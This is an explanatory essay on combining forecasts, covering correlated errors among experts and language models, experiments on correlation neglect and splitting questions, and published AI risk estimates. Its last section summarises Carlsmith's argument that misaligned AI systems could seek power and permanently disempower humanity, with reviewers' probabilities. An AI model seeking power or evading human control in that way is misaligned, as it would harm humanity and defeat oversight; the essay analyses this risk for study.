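The Good Judgment Project selected *superforecasters* for their accuracy in its tournaments. The model also explains why averages from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, though extremizing generally improved the project's average forecasts. Team members worked together and were well informed, so each member's forecast already reflected most of what the team knew. Even without working together, two people who each have 80% of the information must share at least 60% of the total.

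Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 world events, 23 of which happened. An average of 24 people forecast each event. The researchers measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128 and the partial information model 0.123. Giving every event the same probability could have scored 0.152, but only for someone who knew in advance how many of the events would happen. The model did better than both pools, as expected, but the difference is small for a sample of 123 events.

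The model had no past results to learn from in this test, so it estimated the overlap for each event from the forecasts alone. It treated forecasts far from 50% as a sign of good information and similar forecasts as a sign of shared information. When two forecasts are identical, it assumes complete overlap and doesn't extremize, so it would give 2/3 for the coin from the basket even if the forecasters had seen different flips.

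### The effective number of sources

Another way to describe overlap is to ask how many independent forecasters would be as good as the dependent ones you have. Suppose that n forecasters estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. Their errors average zero in the long run and have the same variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the group's average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

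(nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent forecasters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

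Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent experts. Adding more such experts brings this effective number closer to 1 divided by the correlation, so it can never exceed 3.3. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.15 are equivalent to 4.3 independent experts, which is more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.3.

Clemen and Winkler derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Their model concerns estimates of a quantity, and they paid most attention to errors with a joint normal distribution. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of 1/r for equally skilled experts who give probabilities. Survey statisticians use the same expression as Clemen and Winkler to correct for samples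 of similar people, and it is also the factor g in the partial information model, with shared information in place of correlated errors.

The simple formula also requires the experts to be equally accurate and equally correlated, and to share no bias. If they all overestimate inflation by two percentage points, their average will too, however many there are.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases show how much shared errors can limit the benefit of combining models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that an ensemble of epidemic models had an average error 34% below that of a simple baseline, while the best single model's error was 33% below. According to the paper, 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together have had an error about 97% below it. That figure looks too high, because averaging uncorrelated errors divides their typical size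 by the square root of the number of models, which would give about 82%. Even that is a far larger improvement than the real ensemble achieved.

### How often real experts are independent

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) looked for dependence among experts on panels that Delft University of Technology had assembled to study subjects such as water pollution and property prices. The experts had answered test questions with known answers. For each expert and question, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether the expert's middle estimate was too high or too low. They checked whether the experts erred in the same direction more often than independent experts would.

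They rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels they could test. They thought this was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected, but noticed that the rejections came mostly from panels with more test questions. They rejected it in nine of the ten panels with at least 20 questions, and in only three of the 16 with fewer. Many of the panels that passed probably did so because a dozen questions are too few to reveal a moderate correlation.

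Passing the test doesn't mean that dependence is negligible, either. A panel of five property investment managers passed, although their errors had an average correlation of 0.32 on the first 16 questions. If we put that figure into Clemen and Winkler's formula, the five managers were worth about 2.2 independent ones. (This is only a rough guide, because Kallen and Cooke measured the direction of the errors and not their size.)

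Correcting for dependence was harder than detecting it. Kallen and Cooke tried a method that combines the experts' estimates while allowing for their average correlation. For a panel of eight experts with an average correlation of 0.55, it gave narrow ranges that were usually wrong, and it did far worse than weighting the experts equally. For the property managers, it did about as well as equal weighting. The method assumes that all pairs of experts are equally correlated, but in the panel of eight the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.76.

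### Pools of language models

Correlated errors are easier to measure in language models than in people because researchers can ask models the same question hundreds of times. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. Averaging the answers from 30 copies of one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question.

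Fortuna and Bertalanič also had the models read each other's answers and revise their own. Two rounds of revision removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but hardly changed the error the answers shared. Someone who saw only the final answers might have taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasts rather than estimates, asking three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

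That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters who know nothing pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are independent. A correlation of 0.77 means that averaging the three models will improve their Brier score very little, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

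Forecasts can also be similar because they are all accurate. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. Pooling them improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, while the models' individual scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. But the best model did as well as bookmakers' odds when it could look up information shortly before the match, so there may have been little room for pooling to improve the forecasts.

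When models are about equally accurate, the most useful one to add is often the one whose forecasts differ most from the others'. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. Their scale gives 0 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Excluding Grok 4 from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model, because its forecasts differed more from the rest. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers chose and scored the team on the same 113 questions.

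Another way to pool forecasts is to estimate each model's weight from questions that have already resolved. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with 15 models that had to answer without searching the internet. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the linear pool had a Brier score of 0.313, and the logarithmic pool did worse. A pool with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, but the weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast.

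Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the learned pool did only slightly better. The models were badly overconfident. Extremizing would have been the wrong remedy, because it assumes each forecaster is right given what they know and only the average is too cautious.

Learned weights also helped in a larger test. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker models could together match the strongest in their group. At least one pair could in 11 groups, but a successful pair is easy to find in hindsight. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% succeeded with learned weights and 6% with equal weights. When combinations of up to three models were allowed, 12 groups had a successful one, and with up to four or five, 11 did.

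### When there is only one question

Most of the successful corrections for overlap relied on resolved questions. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a later paper on the partial information model, estimated how much forecasters' information overlapped by comparing their forecasts across many questions. This improved on the logarithmic pool by about 2% when the events were still very uncertain, and by 17% and 21% in two settings with less uncertainty. The logarithmic pool stopped improving after about 30 forecasters, while the new method still gained useful information from each additional one.

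Even a long record may not be enough to learn how experts' information overlaps. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past questions needed to find a nearly optimal pooling rule grows exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be correlated in any way. The number of questions doesn't depend on how many experts there are if their information is conditionally independent. In practice people assume a simple pattern, such as equal correlation between every pair of experts, and accept that it may be wrong.

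A one-off event, like the AI catastrophe that experts are asked about in some surveys, has no such record. The experts' forecasts on other subjects may be a poor substitute, because two people who make different mistakes about elections and inflation may still have taken their views on AI from the same book.

The remaining option is to ask the experts where their views came from and check how much the answer depends on the assumed overlap. Suppose the three experts who forecast 1%, 10% and 50% would all have said 5% before they looked at any evidence. The logarithmic pool gives 9.4% if their information overlaps completely, and 29% if it is conditionally independent. If they would have started at 50%, complete overlap still gives 9.4%, but conditional independence gives 0.1%. For an event that has never happened, the experts may disagree about the starting point as much as about anything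 else.

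## Laboratory experiments on overlapping evidence and on splitting questions

A forecaster can discount overlapping evidence only after noticing that it overlaps. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people notice the overlap, and whether they give better answers when they split a question into parts. Most participants were students, and few questions were about the future.

### Do people notice overlap?

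Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, such as peas in a vase. Their information came from four equally accurate computers, A to D, which made independent estimates that were right on average.

Participants saw computer A's estimate directly and got three more numbers from intermediaries. For one group, each intermediary passed on the estimate of a different computer (B, C or D). For the other group, each intermediary first averaged that estimate with A's. In one of the ten rounds, for example, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0:

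| | Computer A | Intermediary 1 | Intermediary 2 | Intermediary 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Overlapping numbers | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information. A participant who saw the overlapping numbers could work out that B's estimate was 9, because the average of 12 and 9 is 10.5. After doing the same for C and D, they should have answered 7.75, like the other group. Someone who just averaged the four visible numbers would answer 9.88, giving A's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

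*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as if each piece were independent. Enke and Zimmermann measured it like this:

neglect = (estimate − correct answer) / (average of the visible numbers − correct answer)

The score is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for someone who ignores the overlap completely. The median estimate in the example was 9.2, which scores 0.68. Each participant's overall score was their median over the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann report that the median participant scored 0.68 in the group with overlapping numbers and 0.05 in the group with separate ones. Each group had 47 people.

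"Correct" here means the best estimate anyone could make from the numbers available. In the example, the container held 10 items and A's estimate was fairly close, so people who ignored the overlap happened to do better in that round. But over the whole experiment, the group with overlapping numbers earned less on average, 10.25 euros compared with 12.92.

These participants knew how the reports were produced, because Enke and Zimmermann gave them a diagram of who reported to whom and made everyone calculate an intermediary's report correctly before starting. Tripling the pay hardly changed the result. People did not improve over the ten rounds, but they got no feedback between rounds. In a market version, people traded assets whose value was the number of items in the container, and learned the true value after each round. Even with this feedback, traders who saw overlapping numbers had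 a median score of 0.69. Prices were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low, and the traders who neglected the overlap most earned the least.

The neglect almost disappeared in a simpler version that differed only in having fewer computers. The median score was 0.00 with overlapping numbers and 0.01 with separate ones. Most people can evidently see that double-counting is a mistake when there is little to keep track of, so the failure in the main version depends on complexity. But as the University of Bonn's *In-class exercise* on the paper notes, the simpler version can't show which step of the reasoning goes wrong. Having fewer numbers makes the overlap easier to notice, but it also makes the arithmetic easier.

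Other versions separated the two explanations.

| Version with overlapping numbers | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Main version | 0.68 |
| Pay tripled | 0.65 |
| Fewer computers | 0.00 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |
| Same people switch between overlapping and separate numbers | 0.02 |

The hint removed most of the neglect without making the arithmetic any easier. Most participants could do the sums but had not realised they needed to.

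Nearly all participants corrected for other distortions, such as when the intermediaries multiplied each estimate by 1.5. In another version, a machine added a known amount to each intermediary's average. Participants typically subtracted that amount and then treated the remaining numbers as independent.

Participants differed a good deal. Enke and Zimmermann used a statistical model to sort them into two types, and estimated that about a sixth were close to the correct answer while the rest had an average score of 0.79. The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. The median score was 0.39 in a version where participants knew the range of likely answers in advance and were paid under a different rule.

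The 2013 working paper includes a more realistic test, in which people estimated Germany's economic growth from two newspaper articles. The articles reported correlated forecasts by different research institutes. Participants again gave too little weight to the overlap.

Not every experiment finds this kind of neglect. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), participants put a value on a lottery after seeing results from it and from another lottery. They knew whether the two were independent, tended to pay out together, or tended to pay out at different times. The experiment found no evidence that participants neglected the correlation because they judged the lottery by its resemblance to past cases. When the lotteries tended to pay out at different times, though, participants' statements about their chances of winning fitted Bayesian reasoning, but the values they put on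 the lottery didn't.

If a hint helps people notice overlap, the next step is to ask them how large the overlap is. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six ways of asking people how strongly two variables are related. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate and least variable answers, and people found it easier than the other methods.

Some of the other methods let people contradict themselves. For example, someone might give one event a 60% chance, a second event a 30% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first happens. That implies a 36% chance of both, which is higher than the 30% chance they gave the second event. Experience with the variables and training in the method both helped somewhat. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help.

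Asking takes almost no effort, although the best of six methods may still be inaccurate, and people can get experience with two measurable variables more easily than with two arguments about something that has never happened.

### Does splitting a question help?

The answer depends on how people split it. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested a method that brings in a related event. Suppose you want the probability that a certain film won an Oscar. You might think there is a 40% chance that it was a box-office hit, a 50% chance that it won if it was a hit, and a 20% chance that it won if it wasn't. The answer is then

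0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or with this method. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to see how consistent the answers were, and scored accuracy with a rule like the Brier score. The split answers were more consistent and more accurate. Kleinmuntz and colleagues said this was because combining several estimates reduces random error and because the combined answers are less often too extreme.

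Random error falls because the method takes a weighted average. If each of the three estimates for the film is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined answer is typically off by about 8 points. The reduction varies with the question. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) derives a formula for how the error depends on the parts.

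Multiplying the stages of a conjunctive argument doesn't have this advantage. If six stages are estimated at 50% each, again with typical errors of 10 points, their product is typically off by about half its value. Kleinmuntz and colleagues' result therefore supports dividing a question into scenarios and averaging over them, as in the calculation that treated strong and ordinary candidates separately. It is much weaker evidence about long chains of stages.

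Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closer to testing such chains in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events that required more than one thing to happen. Participants estimated the probabilities of the compound events directly and also gave the probabilities needed to calculate them, such as the chance of one event and the chance of another given the first.

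The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) or in resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). Participants also did about as well on compound events as on simple ones. This undermines the usual reason for splitting a question, which is that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. However, the study had only 36 participants and could have missed a modest benefit.

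Wright and colleagues also found that 29 of their 36 participants were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Odds are convenient for combining evidence, but untrained people are probably better off stating a probability and converting it to odds afterwards.

### Large numbers and small ones

More studies have tested splitting on questions about quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected in *Judgmental Decomposition* that the method works mainly for very large numbers that people have little feeling for. Someone who can't picture how many shoes a country makes in a year may still have a fair idea of its population and of how many pairs a person buys.

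They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate parts and multiply them. The table gives the average factor by which people's estimates were too high or too low, so 1 would be perfect.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
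| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
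| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved estimates of five of the six large numbers, although the improvements for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It worsened estimates of three of the four smaller numbers.

MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the typical gain for large numbers when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. They subtracted one error factor from the other and took the median difference, 19.8. Dividing the factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

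The estimate for Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can go wrong. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which many participants didn't know well, and the parts were as hard to estimate as the final number. Errors in different parts can also reinforce each other, so if someone overestimates two parts by 20% each, their product is 44% too high. Splitting helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole and their errors in the parts are unrelated. A shared assumption behind the estimates therefore removes some of the benefit.

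People who split the question were also slightly less overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9% were, while people who estimated directly expected 39%, and 11% were. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) had already found that splitting improved calibration when people gave probabilities for uncertain quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong add that splitting was more accurate in the 1993 study for three quantities of at least eight digits.

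MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test very small probabilities, which are as hard to picture as very large numbers. They mention one as another kind of extreme value, the chance that an American will die of botulism next year (about 1 in 100 million). But we can't tell from the experiment whether people estimate the chance of a rare event better by multiplying the probabilities of its stages.

### Is the evidence for splitting weak?

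A forum review, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, found only weak evidence that forecasters benefit from splitting a question into parts, as they do when they multiply the probabilities of an event's stages. It relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research and few comparisons with a control group. In the successful tests, people were extending a series of past figures, such as monthly sales. Their forecasts improved when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, or judged the effects of several special events one at a time.

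In their review, Lawrence and colleagues point out that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. The objection is fair, and it also applies to most of MacGregor and Armstrong's evidence. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people.

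But the review leaves out Kleinmuntz and colleagues, who found that splitting improved probability judgments, and Wright and colleagues, who found no improvement in a study closer to the review's question. Including them doesn't overturn the verdict as long as "weak" means that there is little relevant evidence, but that verdict doesn't show that the method has failed. The experiments don't better support the opposite claim, which the review attributes to Yudkowsky and Gwern, that multiplying stages reliably gives probabilities that are too low.

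A commenter objected that the research on multi-stage sports events must count in favour of splitting, since the obvious way to forecast the winner of the football World Cup is to estimate the chance of winning each match. That is probably right for football, but football forecasters have records of thousands of matches, so they don't have to imagine the later stages. Another commenter argued that even experiments that favour splitting may be misleading, because people who split a question spend more time thinking about it.

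The review proposes a trial that would partly deal with this. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each of 70 questions, randomly choosing whether to split it. The equal time limit is a good idea, but 70 questions are too few. If the Brier scores of individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the averages of two groups of 35 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the trial could detect only a very large benefit or harm. For comparison, the pooling rules that Satopää and colleagues tested on forecasts of world events differed by less than 0.01. A test of long chains would need even more questions, since few of the events would happen.

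### From general knowledge to long-range forecasts

General-knowledge questions are convenient because researchers can score the answers immediately, and they are a good way to study how people combine numbers and how much random error their judgments contain. If averaging over scenarios reduces random error in answers about films, there is no obvious reason why it would not also do so in answers about the next thirty years.

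Averaging won't remove an error that affects every part of an answer. A student who is unsure whether a film was a hit has seen plenty of hits and flops to compare it with. Someone asked how governments would respond to an unprecedented disaster has no such experience and may rely on the same general belief for every part of the question, and that belief could be wrong. A long-range forecaster also has to imagine what they would think after several surprises, which none of the general-knowledge questions required.

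Some experts might neglect the overlap less than students do, since participants with higher cognitive ability neglected it less in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. But higher pay didn't help, and a short hint did, which suggests that an expert could also make the mistake if nothing drew attention to the overlap. Experiments on students can show that the error is easy to make even with full information. But we can't infer from them how large it would be in a professional forecast that took weeks to prepare, so we shouldn't use the median neglect of 0.68 to correct such a forecast.

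### Which way do people err on conjunctions?

People who estimate in their heads how likely several things are to happen together usually guess too high. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, many people read a description of a woman who seemed like a typical feminist and judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hundreds of later studies have found such *conjunction errors*, but they mostly tested whether people's answers were consistent, not how far they were from the true probability.

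Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used boxes of marbles to measure how far people's probability estimates were from the correct values. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own proportion of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind from one box, and of drawing given kinds from two boxes at once. The draws were independent, so the correct answer for two boxes was the product of the two probabilities.

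The students' estimates were too high by an average of only 3 or 4 percentage points for single boxes, but by 18 points for two boxes. After the students had watched twice as many draws, their estimates for two boxes followed the true ranking more closely but were still 17 points too high. In about half of the answers, the students gave two boxes a higher probability than they gave one of those boxes.

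Nilsson and colleagues think that many people average the two probabilities and give more weight to the lower one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, probabilities of 50% and 80% combine to

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%,

while the correct answer for independent events is 40%. Even for dependent events 56% is impossible, because it is higher than the chance of the less likely one.

A second experiment with 41 students tested a simple remedy. All of them first estimated the single-box probabilities. When they then judged pairs of boxes, 20 students could see their own estimates on the screen and 21 had to remember them. The students who relied on memory overestimated by 20 points on average, and the others by 8. Averaging described the answers better than multiplying did for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory. This was true for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.

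The aid didn't help everyone. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates made almost no conjunction errors, while 6 made them nearly every time. Those six were so consistent that they were probably following an incorrect rule.

Despite the apparent conflict, these results are compatible with Yudkowsky's charge that forecasts made by multiplying stages come out too low, because the two errors arise in different ways. People who judge a conjunction as a whole often combine the probabilities wrongly. A forecaster who multiplies stages uses a correct rule but may put in the wrong numbers, for instance by failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones.

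Both errors can occur in the same problem. The candidate in the earlier example had an 8.1% chance of passing all six stages. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gave 1.6%, but averaging them would give 50%, about six times the correct answer.

The marble experiments also provide some evidence about the numbers people would put into a product. In the first experiment, students judged boxes with 95% solid marbles to have about 83% on average, and a box with 20% to have 32%. Suppose that a forecaster made errors of this size with six independent stages:

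| True chance of each stage | Estimate for each stage | True chance of all six | Product of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 74% | 33% |
| 20% | 32% | 1 in 15,600 | 1 in 930 |

A preference for middling numbers therefore makes the product too low when the stages are very likely and too high when they are unlikely. The students estimated single boxes more accurately in the second experiment, where they saw more marbles. If nobody has ever observed a stage, there may be nothing to move its estimate away from the middle.

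Writing down the parts makes sense whichever error is more likely, because it reduces the temptation to average and lets other people check the individual numbers. But the marble draws were independent, so the experiments don't show whether people can condition one stage on another, which was the main difficulty with multiplying stages.

### Weak arguments beside strong ones

Averaging may also affect how people respond to a list of arguments. Kokotajlo suspected that he persuaded fewer people when he added weaker reasons to his best ones. Obermaier and Koch tested this idea in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) with four experiments on German-speaking adults, some recruited from online panels and others mainly through universities.

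Participants read a short article, interview or post in favour of a proposal. Some saw one strong argument, and others saw the same argument after three or four weaker ones. For example, the strong argument for rebuilding a railway line was that it would cut half an hour from the journey, and the weaker arguments were that the ride would be quieter, straighter and smoother. Participants then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

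| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| Rebuild a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Have a yearly health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Arguments that were clearly weak lowered support each time, and moderate ones raised it. Obermaier and Koch had intended the extra arguments for the cultural centre to be weak, and reclassified them as moderate only after support went up. That change would be suspect on its own, but the health-check experiment tested the distinction properly by having a separate group of students rate the arguments beforehand. The moderate ones included advice on diet and savings for the health service, and the weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a break from one's daily routine.

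These results support a milder version of Kokotajlo's suspicion. Someone who wants to persuade should leave out weak arguments but needn't stop at the best two. People also weren't simply averaging the arguments. Participants who saw only the three weak arguments for the railway rated it 2.70. If each of the four arguments had counted equally, the combination would have scored about 2.96, well below the actual 3.47. For the cultural centre, the combined arguments scored higher than either the strong argument or the weaker ones alone, which is impossible for an average.

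Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose topics that participants cared little about, and always put the strong argument last. They measured support for a proposal rather than belief in a factual claim. Support can reasonably fall if the weak arguments reveal something about the person making them. A reader might think that a politician who mentions scratched tiles has run out of good reasons to renovate a swimming pool, much as one of Sinick's commenters expected anyone with a strong argument to leave out the weak ones. Obermaier and Koch didn't investigate what participants were thinking, so they can't distinguish this inference from a mistake in combining the arguments. An experiment that drew the arguments at random, and told participants so, would remove the reason for that inference.

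## Published AI risk estimates built from stages

Several writers have estimated the risk from AI, or the chance of very capable AI arriving, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages. Most tried to avoid the errors Yudkowsky had described (failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and preferring middling probabilities). Their estimates still differ by a factor of millions. Because they gave a probability for each stage, we can see which stages cause the differences and how much the estimates would change if the stages had a common cause.

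### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems with faulty objectives will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He gave each of six premises a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power (65%).
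2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

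The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not change the six figures in the report. He could have doubled the total without changing any one figure much. For example, 74%, 91%, 46%, 74%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10%.

Carlsmith tried to condition his estimates on the earlier premises. He gave the fourth premise 65% because, if the second and third are true, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the loss of all human power, and governments might respond in time.

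He also warned readers that his method was open to the three errors Yudkowsky had described. His premises left out some routes to catastrophe, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his probabilities a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and said he would add a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios. But he pointed out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

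To test whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. As he admitted, this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking with the six premises and had deliberately made the versions consistent.

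His answer was much more sensitive to the probabilities themselves. He got about 1% with low but plausible figures for every premise, and about 40% with high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had been thinking about. He was also uneasy that he discussed these questions mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about AI.

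### The reviewers' answers

Twelve people reviewed the report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Nine of them gave a figure for every premise, and the table compares their figures with Carlsmith's, all as percentages.

| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safety harder | 4. Serious damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
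| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
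| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

A few answers account for much of the spread. The philosopher David Thorstad's total would have been 0.7% if he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both the third and fifth premises. The anonymous reviewer was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about building safe systems and about disempowerment, but expected early warnings to prevent serious damage. Using Carlsmith's 65% for the damage premise alone would have raised this reviewer's total from 2% to 15%.

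Most of the overall figures are the product of the six answers. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave 65% overall.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He put the premises at about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. This seemed a bit low to him because he suspected he hadn't fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy, and he thought some catastrophes would not fit the three premises. Most of his hope for survival came from the possibility that advanced AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

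Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. In his view, survival needs many things to go right, and any one failure could be enough for a catastrophe. This choice greatly affects the estimates of people who hesitate to assign any probability above 80%. Someone who gives each of five steps 80% would get a 33% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all five, but 67% if survival does.

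Logically, it shouldn't matter which outcome someone calculates, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Carlsmith wrote a version estimating the chance of avoiding each problem, and got the matching answer of about 95%. But he kept the same six divisions, which were what Soares was questioning. For example, Carlsmith counted "Nobody deploys a dangerous system" as a single event, although it could require dozens of companies and governments to be careful.

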